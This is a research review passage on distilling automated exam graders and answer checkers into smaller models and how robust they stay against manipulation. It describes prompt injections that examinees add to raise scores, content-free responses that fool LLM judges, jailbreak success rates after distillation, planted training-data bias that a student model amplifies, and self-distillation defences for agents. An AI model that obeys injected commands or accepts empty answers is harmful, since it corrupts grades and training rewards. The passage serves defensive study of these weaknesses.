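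Latif and colleagues describe the student model's accuracy as comparable to the teacher's, but this is true only for Falling Weights. On the largest dataset, the student made more than twice as many errors as the teacher. The student scored about 3 points higher on average than the small network trained without a teacher, but that network apparently had a different design, so the teacher may not account for the whole improvement. The paper doesn't report training the same student model on the human scores alone, which would have shown how much the teacher contributed.

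Latif and colleagues did not test their student model on answers containing attacks. The model is unlikely to act on an injected command, because it was never trained to follow instructions. But it might be easy to game. One of its layers keeps only the strongest value of each feature anywhere in the answer, so an examinee who listed many likely terms might trigger the features of a correct answer.

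Some of the same researchers later used a much larger teacher. In *Generalizable and Efficient Automated Scoring with a Knowledge-Distilled Multi-Task Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), Fang, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion weights, using a separate LoRA adapter for each task. The tasks were chemistry questions for US middle schools, each with 3 to 10 yes-or-no criteria. A single student model with 120 million weights learned seven tasks at once. It consists of BERT followed by several small subnetworks, mixed in different proportions for each task. The student takes up 459 megabytes and the teacher about 40 gigabytes.

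The student model's average Cohen's kappa was 0.656. This statistic measures agreement with the human scores, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Separate BERT models for each task averaged 0.651. The same student design trained without a teacher averaged 0.641, so distillation added only 0.015. It raised kappa on five of the seven tasks, while average accuracy per criterion stayed at about 89%. The results table omits the fine-tuned teachers, so readers can't tell from it how much of their accuracy the student model kept.

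The student model also needs new training for each new question. On two tasks held back from the main experiment, it reached kappas of 0.47 and 0.45 after partial retraining, well below the 0.67 and 0.63 of BERT models trained specifically for those tasks.

Fang and colleagues did not test answers containing attacks either. Their student model receives only the first 100 tokens of an answer, so a command at the end of a longer answer would not reach it. This limit happens to block one route of attack, but it also cuts off long honest answers.

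### Copying a teacher's explanations

When a teacher returns only text, a student model can still learn from its written reasons. Li, Gui and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling ChatGPT for Explainable Automated Student Answer Assessment*, used ChatGPT as the teacher for a grader called AERA. Two of the researchers worked at AQA, a British exam board. The answers came from a public short-answer scoring competition, and the procedure had three steps:

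1. ChatGPT received the question, the expected key points, the rubric, some marked examples and an answer. It wrote a score and a rationale.
2. The researchers compared its scores with the human ones. If ChatGPT was confident and differed from the human score by more than one mark, they considered that the human label might be wrong. To repair faulty rationales, they gave ChatGPT the score and asked it to explain that score.
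3. They fine-tuned Long T5, a smaller open model, to write both the score and the rationale.

AERA's quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 11% higher than ChatGPT's. The student model could outperform its teacher because human scores helped to correct the training data. In a human evaluation, AERA's rationales were comparable to ChatGPT's. Li, Gui and colleagues include no attacked answers in the training procedure they describe, and their main results are for ordinary answers.

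*Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025) applies a similar idea to essays. The student model learns to write the human scores for several traits, such as organisation, followed by a larger LLM's rationales for them. The paper's hypothesis is that this training encourages scores that the model can justify, but its method includes no step for handling adversarial essays.

Student models write one token at a time, so a rationale that comes after the score can't change it. If an injected command raised the score to 9, the student model might then write a plausible explanation of why the answer deserved a 9. A teacher who checked only whether the explanation matched the score would miss the attack.

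### Small graders that need no teacher

Recent results add to the evidence that a small grader may not need distillation. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six low-cost model configurations grade answers to 24 open-ended exam questions, with three repetitions. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between the graders explained 0.2%. Giving a grader more time to reason changed its scores by at most 0.6% of full marks.

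Lin's result shows that the graders were consistent with one another, but all six could share an error. The configurations also wrote answers themselves, and real examinees produce misspellings, half-finished thoughts and misunderstandings that a model might not.

The small models in *Rubric-Based Assessment of Student Reports Using Small Language Models* worked best for criteria tied to clearly identifiable evidence in the text. Fine-tuning can still help with less clear-cut judgements. In *Gumbel Machine* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini fine-tuned on each criterion of two writing datasets reached mean QWKs of 0.624 and 0.601, better than both the larger GPT-4.1 with only a prompt and a fine-tuned BERT-type model.

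Fang and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that prompting was inadequate for their tasks. Without fine-tuning, gpt-oss-20b had a kappa of only about 0.05, hardly better than chance. But they asked the model whether each criterion applied and took the answer from the probabilities of the very next token, although the model is designed to reason before it answers. The low kappa may therefore reflect this set-up more than the model's ability to use a rubric.

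The best recent figures are therefore a kappa of about 0.66 for a distilled science grader and a QWK of about 0.6 for a fine-tuned writing grader, measured differently on different datasets. None of these figures comes from tests on answers written to fool the grader. Lin found no preference for longer answers, which is mildly reassuring about padding, but padding isn't the most effective attack.

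### What an accuracy test leaves out

Suppose a share $p$ of the answers in a test set are attacked. The grader's overall accuracy is

$$A = (1-p)\,A_{\text{clean}} + p\,A_{\text{attacked}}$$

If every answer is honest, $p$ is zero and the second term disappears, so the result is the same whether the grader resists every attack or falls for every one. A larger set of honest answers doesn't help, because it only measures $A_{\text{clean}}$ more precisely. The same equation applies to agreement with a teacher, as in the 4-and-9 example.

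Using real submissions wouldn't help much either. If 2% of them contained attacks, a grader that misgraded every submission with an attack would be only 2 percentage points less accurate than one that resisted them all. The accuracies of Latif and colleagues' teacher models had standard deviations of 1.3 to 1.8 points, so a 2-point difference could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation.

Tests of answer checkers show that more accurate graders are not necessarily more robust on attacked answers.

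### Master-RM, a hardened answer checker

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied models that are given a question, a reference answer and a response, and asked to return YES if the response matches the reference. Developers use these checkers to reward other LLMs for correct answers during training. Many accept responses that contain no answer, such as a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase.

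Zhao and colleagues began building Master-RM, a more robust checker, with 160,000 examples from earlier work by Su and others. A model with seven billion weights (7B) had written the responses, and the larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had labelled them YES or NO. This is response-based distillation, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the teacher. Su and others had already trained a 7B checker, Multi-sub RM, on the same examples, and it provides a baseline for distillation without adversarial examples.

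Zhao and colleagues then added 20,000 adversarial-style negatives. They took questions from the original data, asked GPT-4o-mini to solve them step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each solution. That sentence usually just restates the task, so they labelled all 20,000 examples "NO". They trained two models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, on the combined set.

They tested each checker with ten content-free responses on five sets of reasoning questions. The table gives each checker's average false positive rate across all responses and sets, and its worst rate for any one response on any one set. The last column gives its agreement, measured by kappa, with human judgements of 500 ordinary responses.

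| Checker | Average false positive rate | Worst false positive rate | Kappa with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (the teacher) | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (before training) | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Multi-sub RM, 7B (distillation only) | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM, 7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |
| Master-RM, 32B | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 |

The teacher and Multi-sub RM agree with humans about equally well, at 0.88 and 0.91, so an accuracy test would show little difference between them. But the teacher accepts two thirds of the content-free responses, while Multi-sub RM accepts about one in a hundred. Their prompts differed somewhat, but both included an instruction to reject unclear or incomplete responses.

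In this case the student model was far more robust than its teacher, probably because most of the 160,000 responses were real attempts at an answer, so the training data contained few examples of the teacher's mistake. The student could have been much less robust if the data had included many content-free responses labelled by the teacher.

Zhao and colleagues assigned the 20,000 extra NO labels by rule, which matters for the same reason. If they had asked the teacher to label those first sentences, it would probably have accepted many, and Master-RM would have learned to accept them too. They hardened only the student, whereas the two-step recipe hardens the teacher first.

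### What the extra negatives added

Distillation alone accounted for most of the improvement over the untrained 7B model, reducing the average false positive rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding adversarial-style negative examples reduced it to 0.1%. Nearly all of this second reduction was on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions from many subjects, where the rate fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. On the other four sets, Multi-sub RM, the model trained by distillation alone, was already at 0.1% or below.

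Zhao and colleagues kept all ten test responses out of the negatives, so all the rates are for unseen responses. They report no separate rate for the training examples. Six of the test responses are opening phrases or headings, fairly similar to the first sentences used in training, and the other four are a blank space or punctuation. On NaturalReasoning, the average rate for the phrases and headings fell from 4.3% to 0.6%, and the rate for the blank space and punctuation fell from 6.4% to about 1%.

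This is better transfer than ACTA showed for copied words, but all ten responses, like the training negatives, contain no answer. Master-RM may have learned to reject any response without one. That would be useful, but it wouldn't protect against a wrong answer followed by a persuasive command.

The extra negatives don't seem to have made the 7B checker too strict. Its kappa with humans was 0.90, against 0.91 for Multi-sub RM, a difference too small to mean much with 500 responses. Its accuracy was slightly lower on a public benchmark for answer checkers (94.5% against 95.0%) and slightly higher on a harder version (84.4% against 82.5%).

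The 32B version was less robust than the 7B version, even though adversarial training usually benefits from a larger network. It isn't clear how much the negatives helped the 32B version, because there was no 32B checker trained by distillation alone to compare it with. Among untrained Qwen models, the false positive rate varied irregularly with size. The smallest model, with half a billion weights, had the lowest rate, but its kappa with humans was only 0.10. The rate rose at 1.5 to 3 billion weights, fell at 7 to 14 billion and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. A low false positive rate in a small grader may therefore just mean that it can't recognise correct answers.

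Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest models solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution, ignoring the response. GPT-4 made a similar mistake with copied case descriptions. In support of this explanation, removing the question from the prompt reduced the 72B model's rate from 87.6% to zero on a set of school maths problems, without any training. On NaturalReasoning the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so training has a clearer advantage there.

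Asking for reasoning before the verdict was less dependable. Combined with a majority vote over five attempts, it reduced the 72B model's average rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the untrained 7B model's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Moving the rationale before the score might therefore make a grader like AERA easier to fool.

No one has tested Master-RM against an attack designed for it. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million phrases and sentences for ones resembling the known attacks. Some of the new ones fooled GPT-4o up to half the time, but the paper reports those results only for GPT-4o. Running the same phrases on Master-RM would be easy, and a search guided by Master-RM's verdicts would be a harder test.

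### Checking a reference answer and grading by rubric

A reference checker tests whether a final answer matches the reference, while a rubric grader scores how much of an answer deserves credit. This difference affects the training data and the tests.

A developer can label a content-free response NO without consulting anybody. Under a rubric, automatically scoring the first sentence of an exam answer zero is risky, because that sentence may already earn a mark. A grader trained on thousands of such labels might learn to withhold partial credit. Pasting attacks into answers with known scores avoids this.

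The false positive rate measures most of what matters for a checker, but tests of a rubric grader also need to measure how much an attack changes the score. In all of Zhao and colleagues' test responses, the attack replaced the whole answer, so Master-RM's published tests don't cover attacks added to honest work.

Grading is closer to checking when an exam question has an official answer. When Lin removed parts of the rubric, the official answer accounted for nearly all of the rubric's effect, so a grader for such questions may behave much like a checker. Master-RM's training method would probably transfer better to these questions than to essays, which have no single reference answer. But supplying an official answer does not by itself protect a grader, since the 72B teacher accepted empty responses even though it was always given the reference answer.

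## What happens to safe behaviour when a language model is distilled

Zhao and colleagues' answer checkers show that a student model can be much harder to fool than its teacher, but experiments on refusals have often found the opposite. Developers train general-purpose LLMs to refuse harmful requests, and several research groups have measured whether small models still do so after distillation. Refusing a request differs from marking an answer, so the results apply to graders only by analogy. However, the researchers tested their student models on hostile inputs before and after training, which the studies of distilled exam graders did not do.

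### Learning refusals from a safer model

A harmful request can get past a model's safety training simply because it isn't in English. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this by distilling refusals from a safer model, OpenAI's o1-mini, into three small open models.

The study used response-based distillation. o1-mini answered about 28,000 harmful or sensitive prompts in ten languages, and the student models learned to reproduce its written responses through LoRA adapters. The test used 3,150 other prompts in ten languages, only four of which were among the training languages. GPT-4o labelled each response safe, unsafe or invalid (incoherent or irrelevant). The jailbreak success rate is the share of prompts that got an unsafe response.

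The teacher's rate was 3.1%, lower than any student model's before training, so a student that copied it well should have become safer.

| Student model | Before training | After, main run | After, mean of repeated runs | After, simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 12.4% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 19.7% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 8.6% | 4.0% |

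Gemma's rate roughly quadrupled, and the five runs gave similar results, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Qwen's increase was much smaller but just as consistent. Llama's rate didn't clearly change, since three of its four runs ended slightly below the starting rate. (Zhang and colleagues print a mean of 12.73% for Llama, but the four results they list average 12.37%.)

The damage also occurred without LoRA and in larger models. Gemma's rate also rose to 19.8% when the researchers trained all its weights. Among larger models, the rate rose from 3.2% to 11.6% for Llama-2-13B and from 4.8% to 11.6% for Gemma-3-12B, but only from 6.9% to 7.7% for Qwen3-14B.

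Part of Qwen3-8B's increase in unsafe responses may come from better Swahili. Before training, 87% of its Swahili responses were invalid. Training reduced that share by about 10 percentage points, and the share of unsafe Swahili responses rose by about as much. Swahili supplied a tenth of the test prompts, so this alone would add about 1 point to the overall unsafe rate, more than a third of the increase in the main run. A model that avoids harmful advice in Swahili only because it can't write the language isn't robust, just as a low false positive rate didn't make Zhao and colleagues' smallest checker robust.

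All three student models also got worse at GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Llama's accuracy fell from 70.4% to 62.6%, Gemma's from 60.6% to 53.0% and Qwen's from 92.1% to 87.5%.

### Borderline answers, teacher flaws and forgetting

Zhang and colleagues propose three causes, which they think reinforced one another.

First, o1-mini didn't always refuse outright. When asked whether Hitler had any good ideas, it condemned him but also discussed motorways and unemployment. After training on such responses, Gemma answered the same question with a list of his ideas and the people they appealed to. Another LLM classified 33.1% of o1-mini's responses as borderline, like the one about Hitler, 57.2% as simple refusals and the rest as neither.

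When the researchers trained the student models only on the simple refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than they were at the start. Gemma still became less safe, but by 7 points rather than 16.6. This is the best evidence for any of the three causes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the borderline responses, because the filtering also removed the "neither" group, which could include responses that complied with a harmful request, and made the training set 43% smaller. Training on a random sample of the same size would show how much of the improvement came from having less data.

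A model trained only on simple refusals may also refuse harmless requests, and the jailbreak success rate doesn't measure this. All three models still solved more than half of the maths problems, so they weren't refusing everything, but Zhang and colleagues don't report a direct test of excessive refusal.

The second proposed cause is that the student models magnified flaws in the teacher. The experiment didn't test this directly, but Zhang and colleagues could compare the prompts that o1-mini failed with those that each student model failed, since they ran both on the same test. The differences between the student models count against it as the main cause, because all three learned from the same responses, yet the average change ranged from none to almost 15 points.

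Distillation can amplify a flaw that somebody plants deliberately. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, researchers added 25 biased examples to a teacher model's training data, 0.25% of the total. On the targeted task, the teacher gave biased responses 69.4% of the time and the student model 76.9%. When the researchers aimed for a bias across many tasks, it appeared in the student's responses to unfamiliar tasks about 6 to 29 times as often as in the teacher's.

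A planted bias gives the student model many examples of the same mistake, such as recommending one particular shop. o1-mini's failures were rare and probably varied, so they would be harder to learn. A grader could have either kind of flaw. If a teacher always overmarks answers that contain a certain phrase, the student model could easily learn to do the same, whereas occasional random errors would partly cancel out. Using several teachers might help with consistent flaws if the teachers don't share them. Maloyan notes that an ensemble of robust teachers can produce a more robust student model than a single teacher.

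Zhang and colleagues consider the third cause, forgetting, the most important. Training on a narrow task can erase earlier abilities, and they cite the lower maths scores as evidence. But the models trained on simple refusals lost about as much maths accuracy as the others. Llama's maths accuracy fell to 61.5%, yet jailbreaks against it succeeded less than half as often as before. Losing maths ability therefore doesn't imply losing safety, although Gemma may have forgotten some of its refusal training specifically.

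The maths scores are also a slightly unreliable measure of ability. The instructions for Llama and Qwen were to solve each problem step by step but give only the final number. Training on short refusals may have made them write less working, which would lower their accuracy even if they had lost no mathematical ability.

### Is distillation to blame, or any fine-tuning?

Zhang and colleagues compared each student model only with itself before training, so they can't tell whether learning from a teacher caused the rise in jailbreak success rates. They cite Qi and others, who found that fine-tuning on harmless data written by people can also weaken a model's safety. A better control would be to train the same models on the same prompts with refusals written by people or by each student model itself. If jailbreak success rates rose just as much, learning from a teacher would not be the cause.

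Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, did include a control without a teacher, though on a different task. They trained three small models on about 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers, with no harmful requests. One version of each model learned only from these answers. Another learned from the answers and from a larger model's probabilities, with equal weight on each. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests from two test sets, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench.

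| Student model | Before training: SORRY-Bench / HarmBench | Fine-tuned without a teacher | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% / 12.2% | 28.7% / 22.5% | 30.9% / 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.0% / 11.6% | 53.2% / 13.3% | 51.4% / 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.3% / 17.7% | 41.7% / 31.9% | 41.0% / 30.8% |

Much of the damage also occurred with ordinary fine-tuning, which uses no teacher. Distillation was no worse than fine-tuning for Qwen on both test sets and for Gemma on SORRY-Bench. It was clearly worse for Llama on HarmBench, where the compliance rate rose by 28 points with a teacher and 10 without one. Distillation can therefore add to the damage, but a safety loss after distillation isn't by itself evidence that the teacher caused it.

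The distilled models' answers to ordinary instructions matched the reference answers better than before, with average overlap scores rising from about 20–22 to 29–30. Anyone checking only this usual measure of success would have missed the problem.

The format of the training prompts also affected the results. The models in the table were trained on prompts in chat format, which uses special markers to separate the user's text from the model's reply. When both teacher and student received the prompts as plain text instead, Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench rose only to 19.2% and Qwen's fell slightly, but Llama's rate on HarmBench still rose to 29.8%. The safety tests used chat format for all the models.

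Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student model's format is the main cause, but their other results don't fit this well. When only the student used chat format, Gemma complied with 18.3% of SORRY-Bench requests, slightly fewer than when neither model used it. The large increase appeared only when both models used it. Ordinary fine-tuning in chat format had raised Gemma's rate to 53.2%, and adding a teacher that received plain text seems to have prevented most of that increase. This comparison includes only safety results, so it doesn't rule out that the models also learned less from their training.

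*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) also found that harmless training data did not preserve safe behaviour. A student model trained on a medical model's harmless answers, without any refusals, gave unsafe completions 86% of the time, compared with 46% for the base model before training and 66% for Meditron-7B, a medical LLM.

### Would the teacher's probabilities help?

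As Zhang and colleagues summarise it, *To Distill or Not to Distill*, an anonymous paper submitted to ICLR 2026, found that student models became less safe when trained on either a teacher's written responses or its probabilities, and that using probabilities did about 50% more damage. Probabilities might be expected to pass on safe behaviour more reliably, because they contain more information than written responses. The paper attributes these results partly to the student models becoming less certain about which token to write next when they receive harmful requests.

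Zhang and colleagues describe the result as proven, which is too strong a claim to base on a single paper that was still under review when they cited it. Budathoki and colleagues' experiment doesn't resolve the question, because the models they trained without a teacher learned from the dataset's answers rather than from a teacher's answers. Still, a developer with access to a grader's full probabilities shouldn't assume that using them will make the grader's robustness easier to pass on.

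### Where safe behaviour did transfer

The simple-refusal experiment also gave a fairly strong positive result. Llama's jailbreak success rate fell from 12.5% to 5.9%, much closer to the teacher's 3.1%, and Qwen's fell from 5.7% to 4.0%. Six of the ten test languages were absent from the training data, so the improvement probably extended beyond the languages in which the models were trained to refuse. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which distillation improved the robustness of image classifiers and the safety of LLMs in English. If the result holds up in repeated runs, it would mean that a student can learn safe behaviour from a teacher's written responses when the developer chooses them carefully.

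Another approach doesn't require changing the student model's weights. In *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues distil the safety behaviour of guard models into a soft prompt, a short sequence of learned vectors placed before the user's text. They report a better balance between safety and usefulness than they got from LoRA adapters or from optimising the soft prompt without distillation. The method also adds very little memory or computation.

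This is promising for graders because a guard model was the best defence in Li and colleagues' tests. In principle, a school could use a large grader protected by PIGuard as the teacher and distil the whole system's scores into a soft prompt for a small grader. But a guard model only has to recognise harmful text, while a grader also has to score the rest of the answer correctly, and a soft prompt may be too small to teach a weak model both.

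Distillation can also make a student model more like its teacher overall without reproducing the teacher's behaviour on unusual inputs. In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, Hasan (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on their teachers' responses to a varied set of prompts. Both students' responses became closer in meaning to their teachers'. Qwen's average similarity score rose from 0.788 to 0.862, and Llama's rose from 0.814 to 0.874.

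Hasan then showed another LLM pairs of responses and asked it to identify the teacher's. If it is right with probability $P$, its advantage over guessing is

$$\text{Adv} = \left|P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

For Qwen, the judge's advantage fell from 0.158 before distillation to 0.081 afterwards, which means its accuracy fell from about 66% to about 58%. This is a real improvement, but differences remained, most visibly in style and formatting, in technical subjects and on prompts altered to test robustness. The altered prompts are the most relevant to graders. However, a difference from the teacher isn't necessarily a mistake, and the judge's ability to recognise the teacher's writing style doesn't mean that the student model is easier to manipulate.

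### Earlier tests of compressed models

Researchers found gaps between accuracy and robustness in smaller language models before they began distilling chatbots. The *RoSearch* experiments with BERT are one example. Wang also cites research on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In that research, better results on familiar test data didn't necessarily make a model more robust on unfamiliar data.

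The clearest figures Wang gives come from MetaCompress, a method for testing distilled models of computer code. It changes a program in ways that shouldn't affect what it does, then compares the teacher and student models' responses. Under attack, the student's performance fell by up to 285% more than the teacher's, so if the teacher lost 10 points, the student would lose 38.5. The tests also revealed behavioural discrepancies of up to 62% between the two models, which ordinary accuracy tests had missed.

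These older models didn't follow instructions, so forgotten refusals can't explain the gap. They are closer to graders in that they return a label that is right or wrong. But their attackers caused errors by changing the wording of a sentence or program, whereas an examinee can also ask an LLM grader for more marks.

### From refusing requests to marking answers

A model should refuse a harmful request, but a grader that receives an injected command should ignore it and give the score it would have given without the command. If a student grader learned to reject anything suspicious, it would resist manipulation but might also give no marks to an honest networking answer that included a configuration command. A jailbreak success rate would not show this problem, but measuring the score shift in both directions and the MAE on honest answers would.

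Small open models also start with less resistance to injection, so they have less to lose in distillation. Gemma and Qwen refused most harmful requests before training, so careless fine-tuning could easily make them refuse fewer. By contrast, in Li and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B raised the score every time an examinee added a hand-written command. Preserving such a grader's existing behaviour would achieve very little, so its resistance would have to come from the distillation data.

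Training on a narrow task might even help, since a model that has learned to write only scores could become less likely to follow other instructions. Zhao and colleagues' distilled checker did become much more robust than the model it started from. None of the refusal experiments tests this, because they all use models that still answer general requests.

The finding about borderline responses may also apply to grading, in a different form. Suppose a teacher model grading an answer notes that it contains a request for full marks, discusses whether to comply, and then gives the correct score of 4. A student model trained on that explanation might learn either to ignore such requests or to treat them as relevant. Training one copy of the student on the explanations and another on the scores alone, then attacking both, would show which happens.

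The effect on safety also depends on the student model. Training on the same 28,000 responses left Llama about as safe as before but made Gemma much less safe, so a successful test on one small grader wouldn't show that another was safe to use. Variation between training runs is less of a concern, because Gemma and Qwen became less safe in every run.

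## Distilling a model into itself to make it ignore injected text

The small models in the refusal experiments learned from another model's responses or probabilities, and some lost safe behaviour they already had. In self-distillation, the teacher is instead a frozen copy of the student, so the resulting model is no smaller or cheaper to run. The aim is for the model to behave on attacked input as it already does on clean input.

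This is a form of consistency training, which teaches a model to ignore irrelevant additions to its prompt. Irpan and colleagues trained a model to give the same response with the additions as it gives to the plain prompt. They also tried training its internal activations to match those on the plain prompt. *RAISED* uses the same target for clean and attacked inputs, as SteadyEval does, but its target is the model's own next-token probabilities.

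### How RAISED works

RAISED protects AI agents, which are LLMs that carry out tasks with tools such as email and web search. An attacker plants commands in something a tool returns, such as an email. Like a grader, the agent needs the information in the text it reads but shouldn't obey the attacker's commands.

Before training, the frozen copy produces the data. It invents tasks with simulated tools, solves them without any attack, and then writes injections to insert into the tools' outputs. It writes the injections without access to the user's request. The researchers kept 10,000 correctly solved tasks for each model. For every token in a solution, they recorded the frozen copy's probabilities for the 256 most likely tokens and the total probability of all the others.

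The trainable copy starts with the same weights and learns through a LoRA adapter. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau} \sum_{i} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid h_i) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid h'_i)\big), \qquad h'_i \in \{h_i, \tilde h_i\}$$

Here $\tau$ is a solved task, $i$ indexes the tokens that the model wrote while solving it, and $h_i$ is everything that came before token $i$. $\tilde h_i$ is the same history with injections in its tool outputs. The frozen copy always computes its probabilities, $p_0$, from the clean history $h_i$, even when the trainable copy receives $\tilde h_i$.

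About half the training examples contain injections. On these, the loss falls only if the trainable copy predicts what it would have written without the injection, which trains it to resist the injection. The other half are clean and limit side effects. They contribute nothing to the loss at first, because the two copies are identical and the divergence between them is zero. Once the injected examples have begun to change the weights, the clean examples penalise any change that also affects ordinary tasks.

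### The same loss for a grader

The table uses the earlier example of an answer that deserves a 4 but gets a 9 when the examinee adds a command. It shows made-up probabilities for four possible scores and each row's KL divergence from the target.

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy, clean answer (the target) | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.02 | – |
| Trainable copy before training, clean answer | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0 |
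| Trainable copy before training, attacked answer | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 1.49 |
| A copy that has become too strict, either answer | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Both answers have the same target distribution, so training has to move the third row towards the first while leaving the second where it is. The last row shows that the loss also discourages excessive strictness. A grader that started withholding a mark would incur a loss of 0.56 on both the clean and the attacked answer, because the shared target puts most of its probability on 4.

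Nobody appears to have trained a grader this way. It should be fairly easy to set up, since a developer needs only honest answers, a supply of injections and access to the grader's probabilities. *SecOPD*, which uses the same kind of teacher, lists as a limitation that the system must be able to distinguish the untrusted part of its input. This isn't a problem for grading, where the untrusted part is always the answer.

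Self-distillation trains the grader to reproduce its own score, even when that score is wrong. Deng and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5-72B marked a significant portion of irrelevant answers as partially correct. Self-distillation would preserve that leniency and extend it to answers containing injected text. Irpan and colleagues warn that consistency training can make a model consistently wrong, and they kept only prompts to which the model already responded well. A developer with human scores could similarly leave out answers that the grader scores inaccurately.

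A further difficulty affects graders that write comments before the score, but not those that output only a score. RAISED trains the model only on continuations of the frozen copy's clean text. If an attack gets the grader to begin with "This excellent answer", the grader has to continue from an opening that may never have appeared in its training. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) reports a similar weakness in an adversarially trained model, which had learned to open with a refusal but refused much less often when given the first few words of a compliant response. That paper's method and SecOPD both compare the two copies on text that the student model writes under attack, which should help.

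### Less drift than with other training methods

Suppose the developer instead used supervised fine-tuning on the written score "4". The loss would be $-\ln p(4)$, which is 0.36 for the clean answer even though the grader is already right. The loss reaches zero only when $p(4) = 1$, so training would gradually remove the 0.18 probability the grader had given to a 5.

Preference training instead uses pairs of responses, such as a preferred "4" and a rejected "9", and raises the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's. By this measure, a grader would improve if its probability for 9 fell from 0.80 to 0.01 while its probability for 4 also fell, from 0.15 to 0.10. The remaining 0.89 would go to other scores. A derivation in *RAISED* shows that a single update can lower both probabilities when the two responses' gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's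 gradient is larger.

To measure such drift, the researchers trained Gemma-4-12B in all three ways on the same 5,000 tasks with the same injections. They then took 500 ordinary questions the original model had answered correctly and compared each trained model's probabilities with the original's at every token of those answers. The average divergence was 0.0010 for self-distillation, 44 times lower than for supervised fine-tuning and 29 times lower than for preference training. The self-distilled model and the original ranked the same token first at 99.3% of positions.

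This test favours self-distillation, because its loss on clean examples is the same kind of divergence that the test measures. But the test questions involved neither tools nor injections, so drift was also small on tasks unlike those used in training. The researchers acknowledge that the measurement doesn't prove that drift makes a model less useful.

A second experiment measured usefulness directly. The first three trained models in the table learned from the public dataset Glaive, and the last two from tasks the model had generated itself. AgentDojo and AgentDyn are sets of simulated agent tasks, such as banking and online shopping. An attack succeeds if the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

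| Training | AgentDojo: clean tasks completed | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: clean tasks completed | AgentDyn: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| Supervised, Glaive | 73.2% | 0.5% | 17.5% | 1.5% |
| Preference, Glaive | 79.1% | 1.8% | 48.6% | 2.3% |
| Self-distillation, Glaive | 80.1% | 1.1% | 55.5% | 2.1% |
| Preference, own tasks | 82.2% | 1.0% | 55.6% | 1.6% |
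| Self-distillation, own tasks | 83.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% |

All the methods stopped nearly all the attacks, and they differed mainly in how much of the model's usefulness they kept. After supervised fine-tuning, the model completed fewer than a third as many clean AgentDyn tasks as before. Self-distillation kept more usefulness than preference training did, but the choice of training data mattered about as much as the choice between these two methods. When both used the model's own tasks as training data, the gap between them was small enough to be chance, since each figure averages only three training runs.

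The supervised result may also be worse than necessary. The researchers describe its targets only as fixed responses, and they say drift occurs when such responses come from another source. Training on the model's own clean responses, as Irpan and colleagues did, would show how much of the damage came from the source of the text and how much from ignoring the probabilities.

### Results for three models

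The full method used each model's own tasks. The table gives the results before and after training.

| Model and benchmark | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B, AgentDojo | 39.5% → 1.0% | 64.0% → 80.5% | 84.5% → 83.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B, AgentDyn | 53.4% → 1.6% | 55.5% → 55.5% | 61.7% → 60.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, AgentDojo | 11.7% → 0.5% | 39.9% → 46.4% | 48.5% → 50.2% |
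| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, AgentDyn | 17.6% → 1.9% | 19.6% → 25.4% | 25.0% → 25.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, AgentDojo | 5.8% → 0.9% | 80.0% → 84.1% | 88.7% → 87.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, AgentDyn | 4.2% → 0.1% | 64.8% → 65.1% | 66.7% → 68.3% |

After training, Gemma completed one percentage point fewer of the clean tasks on AgentDojo and 16.5 points more of the tasks under attack. On AgentDyn, blocking the attacks didn't help it complete more of the users' tasks. This is possible because an agent can do what both the user and the attacker want. Before training, Gemma must have done both in at least 9% of the attacked AgentDyn cases, since its rates of completing the user's task and the attacker's task add up to about 109%. A grader can't satisfy both sides with a single score, so an attack on a grader directly targets the output that the school needs. Results on agents may therefore not predict how well the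 method would work for graders.

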